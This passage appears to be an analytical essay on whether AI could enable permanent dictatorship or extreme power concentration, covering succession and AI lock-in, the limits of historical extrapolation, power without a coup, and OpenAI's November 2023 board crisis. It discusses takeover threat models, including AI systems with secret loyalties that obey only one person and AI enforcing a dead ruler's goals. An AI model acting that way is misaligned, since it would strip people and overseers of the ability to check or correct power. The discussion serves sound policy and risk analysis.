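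Succession matters so much because even a small chance of changing course each time adds up over many successions. If each ruler lasts 20 years, a regime that survives for a thousand years goes through about 50 successions. If each succession has a 10% chance of bringing in someone who changes course, the regime has only a 0.5% chance of keeping to its original course throughout. For an even chance, the risk at each succession would have to be about 1.4%.

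Succession is a weaker limit on regimes than on individual rulers. The Journal of Democracy essay found that a dictator's death in office seldom leads to regime change. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 38 years after Stalin, and North Korea has passed from father to son twice without becoming much freer. But even a loyal party can't guarantee that the next leader will want the same things as the last. An essay in Prospect argues that Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping dominate their countries so completely that neither could ensure an orderly succession even by naming an heir.

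Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain in *AGI and Lock-in* how AI might remove this limit. A computer can store a detailed description of a ruler's goals and correct any copying errors, so the description need never change. AI systems that do not age could then act on it after the ruler died, and new systems could replace old ones without the disagreements that divide human heirs. If those systems also controlled an institution too strong for anyone to overthrow, they might pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer.

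This would require far more reliable control of AI than anyone has achieved. A small error in the systems' goals could grow over many generations, and a dictator could not correct it after his death. The other limits would also have to disappear. Even if it never faced a succession, a regime with a 1% chance each year of losing a war or falling to a revolt would have about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years.

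Hadshar discussed those other limits in an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025. She pointed out that rival states conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. A single world power would have no such rivals. Several powers might also agree to divide the world permanently and have AI systems enforce the deal, though she is not sure this is technically possible.

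Caplan put a 5% probability on a world totalitarian government that lasts at least a thousand years. Yet he wrote on Econlib (2008) that the book containing his chapter had not scared him, and that nuclear war was the only threat in it that concerned him. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the risk much lower. No such government has ever existed, so nobody can check either estimate against past cases.

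### Relying on history and then setting it aside

These warnings seem to use history in conflicting ways. The people who give them cite Stalin and Hitler as evidence of what a ruler with AI might do. But if a sceptic replies that such rulers have always died, lost wars or lost their followers, the same people answer that AI makes those precedents irrelevant.

A reader can reasonably accept one part of a precedent and reject another. If a prison dismisses all its guards, its records are still good evidence that prisoners want to escape, but the small number of past escapes no longer indicates how many will succeed. Past dictators may likewise be good evidence of how much power rulers want, but poor evidence of what would limit them if they had AI.

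People can dismiss any unwelcome precedent by saying that AI is different. If nobody has ever conquered the world, they can reply that a superintelligence would be cleverer than anyone who tried. If conquest has always required allies, they can say that a clever enough system would manage without them. If existing AI systems have done nothing of the kind, they can say that future ones will. Because they can give the imagined system any ability they need it to have, no past or present evidence could count against their argument.

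Such reasoning also has a poor record. People have often predicted that an invention would overturn every earlier pattern of politics or economics, and most of them exaggerated. Historians with full archives still disagree about why war broke out in 1914, and it should be harder to predict what an unprecedented technology will do from general ideas about intelligence.

But it would be just as dogmatic to insist that AI must follow every earlier pattern. Electricity and the internet did not make most workers unnecessary. That is weak evidence that AI won't, because AI is meant to do the thinking that those inventions left to people.

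The best reply to the sceptic is to name the particular cause that AI would change and say what evidence would show the change happening. For the limits on rulers, it might look like this:

| Past limit | What AI would have to change | Evidence that the limit is weakening | Evidence that it is holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers refuse orders | Machines fight without human consent | Large autonomous forces answer to one official | Orders to such forces need several people's approval |
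| Officials and engineers refuse or warn others | AI does their work out of sight | Very few people can see how a company uses its best models | Staff and outside auditors can inspect that use |
| Workers strike | The economy runs without them | Long strikes no longer cost governments or owners much | Strikes still win concessions |
| Rulers die | AI keeps to a dead ruler's goals | AI systems preserve a goal exactly while building their successors | Goals shift from one generation of AI to the next |

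Filling in such a table is useful because it commits a person to claims that evidence could show to be wrong. For example, if armies adopted millions of autonomous weapons but kept many people in charge of them, the fear of rule by one person would deserve less weight. Sceptics should also say which evidence in the third column would change their minds.

### How far the evidence reaches

Even if the right causes have been identified, it is hard to say how much would change. The political scientists King and Zeng (2006) explain why with an example in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*. If a statistical model estimates that an extra year of education raises someone's income by $1,000 a year, it also implies that 50 extra years would raise it by $50,000. The calculation is the same, but nobody should believe the second result, because the data include no one with that much education.

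They then prove a general rule. Take two models that fit the data about equally well, and suppose that neither can rise or fall more steeply than some fixed rate. At any point outside the data,

largest possible disagreement ≈ (steepest slope of model 1 + steepest slope of model 2) × distance from the data

If the steepest slopes are 2 and 3, the models can differ by at most 5 at a distance of 1, but by as much as 50 at a distance of 10. The models might still agree far from the data, but the data don't guarantee it. The usual margins of error don't account for this possible disagreement, because they are calculated as if the chosen model were correct.

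Suppose, as an invented example, that no country has ever replaced more than 10% of its soldiers with machines that obey one person. Three models describe how the chance of a coup in the next decade depends on that share:

| Soldiers replaced | Steady rise | Accelerating rise | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 100% | 11% | 56% | 2.8% |

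Coups are so rare that nobody could tell these models apart using any record of cases between 0% and 10%. At 100%, one model predicts a coup more often than not, while another predicts hardly any change. People who defended different models would disagree about the future only because of the model they had chosen, since they would agree about every known case.

King and Zeng say that the only remedies are better data, better theory or a different question, so a more sophisticated model would not help. Better data could come from countries that automate part of their armies or civil services. Better theory would explain why soldiers obey and when they stop. A different question might be what happens if a country goes from 10% to 15% automation. The answer would be more useful to a defence ministry than a forecast for 100%.

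Ordinary research can fail this test. In *When Can History Be Our Guide* (2007), King and Zeng find that many scholars studying the effects of democracy unknowingly relied more on their assumptions than on their evidence. They also find that a well-known study of United Nations peacebuilding drew its main conclusion from comparisons too far from its data. Those scholars were writing about real countries in the recent past, and a world that one person rules through AI is much further from anything on record.

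Critics proposed other tests, which depend on assumptions that historical data cannot check. In their reply, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2009) accept that their own tests may be too cautious if such assumptions are correct. A well-tested theory can therefore support conclusions beyond the data, as it did in Bethe's calculation about the atmosphere. But nobody has such a theory of how people or armies behave once a ruler no longer needs them, so we should doubt confident predictions of permanent dictatorship as much as confident predictions that the old limits will hold.

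### Power without a coup

Hadshar told Qureshi that power could become extremely concentrated even if nobody staged a coup. Almost everyone now has some leverage because governments and employers need their labour. If AI did all the valuable work, most people would lose that leverage. Governments could fund themselves with revenue from AI companies instead of taxes on wages, and rich people could buy as much AI labour as their computers could run, without persuading anyone to work for them.

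She imagines a United States that still holds elections but is no longer a democracy, though no one could say exactly when that changed. Political parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems, so the candidates all suit the technology companies. The candidates compete by offering voters larger state payments, and voters are fairly content because they are getting richer. A small group decides foreign policy and investment and influences what everybody else believes.

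Part of this account has a historical precedent. Hadshar compares governments that live on AI revenue to oil-rich autocracies, which depend less on taxing their people. Norway, however, was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, so a country with strong institutions might also keep them when AI revenue arrives. But Norwegians went on working and paying taxes, so their example does not show what would happen if a government no longer needed its people's labour at all.

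Hadshar gives several reasons why people might not prevent a future in which almost all of them would lose power. Events may move too fast, people may not notice what is happening, and other crises may distract them. Many of those with enough influence to resist might also be making a great deal of money. These reasons are plausible, but they make her prediction hard to test, since public calm would fit it as well as public alarm. A better test would measure something definite, such as how often governments still give way to strikes or lose elections that their richest supporters wanted them to win.

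Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats a similar future as an unlikely but extreme possibility, alongside one of abundance and greater freedom. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* warns that AI might give the state so much capacity for surveillance and control that it becomes despotic, or might strengthen private groups until the state loses its authority. Measures against one of these failures can make the other more likely. Hadshar notes that checking AI systems for secret loyalties would make a coup by a company harder, but might also make companies less able to restrain an abusive government.

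### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI once had a stronger formal check on its chief executive than most companies have. A non-profit board controlled the company and could dismiss him without asking investors. On 17 November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to him and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove him. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

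Amodei thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate for AI companies, because its purpose is to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. The OpenAI case suggests a further problem, since its board had a wider purpose and still could not enforce its most important decision.

One case proves that such a check can fail, but not that it usually will. Boards dismiss chief executives fairly often, and most of those dismissals last. OpenAI's directors gave little explanation, even to their own staff, so a better-prepared board might have prevailed. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Nobody had accused Altman of trying to seize power, and employees who supported him in a dispute about candour might have abandoned him over something worse.

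The case also complicates the idea that people who can refuse will restrain a leader, because OpenAI's employees threatened to stop work in order to bring their leader back. If AI had been doing most of their jobs, the threat would have had much less force. The board could then have kept Altman out if it controlled the AI systems, but if Altman controlled them, he could have ignored both the board and the staff. Replacing employees with AI shifts power from whoever has their support to whoever controls the AI systems.

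### Whether AI depends on its founders

Altman's removal might have changed who controlled OpenAI's technology without slowing its development much. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, many of the same people would have kept building similar models, probably in the same data centres, since OpenAI already relied on Microsoft's.

Amodei argues more broadly that powerful AI was probably inevitable once people invented the transistor, because the recipe is so simple, and that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. He runs an AI company, so this view suits his interests, but recent history gives it some support. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and Google had a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google and Anthropic both released competitors within five months. If OpenAI had never existed, other companies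 could have built similar chatbots.

The companies that could have taken OpenAI's place might have moved more slowly. Google had kept its chatbot from the public, and it hurried to release one after ChatGPT's success. Without OpenAI, the commercial race might have started a year or more later, though nobody can say how long Google would have waited. Powerful AI would therefore probably have arrived without any particular founder, though a few of them may have affected when it did.

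Founders are probably hardest to replace when it comes to the rules they set. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance, and another chief executive might have agreed. Finding out would require studying what the likely replacements wanted, as Kotkin did for the men who might have ruled instead of Stalin. Amodei's own list of dangerous actors puts the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that lead in AI, then other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies last. Forethought considers the heads of AI projects among the people most likely to stage a coup.

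AI could also make these people harder to replace. While several companies have similar models and their employees can leave for a competitor, a reckless executive is fairly easy to work around. If one company gained a long lead and its AI obeyed only the person in charge, no competitor or employee could make up for that person's decisions. The studies of national leaders are consistent with this, since they mostly found larger effects among rulers with fewer constraints, but those rulers all still needed people to obey them.
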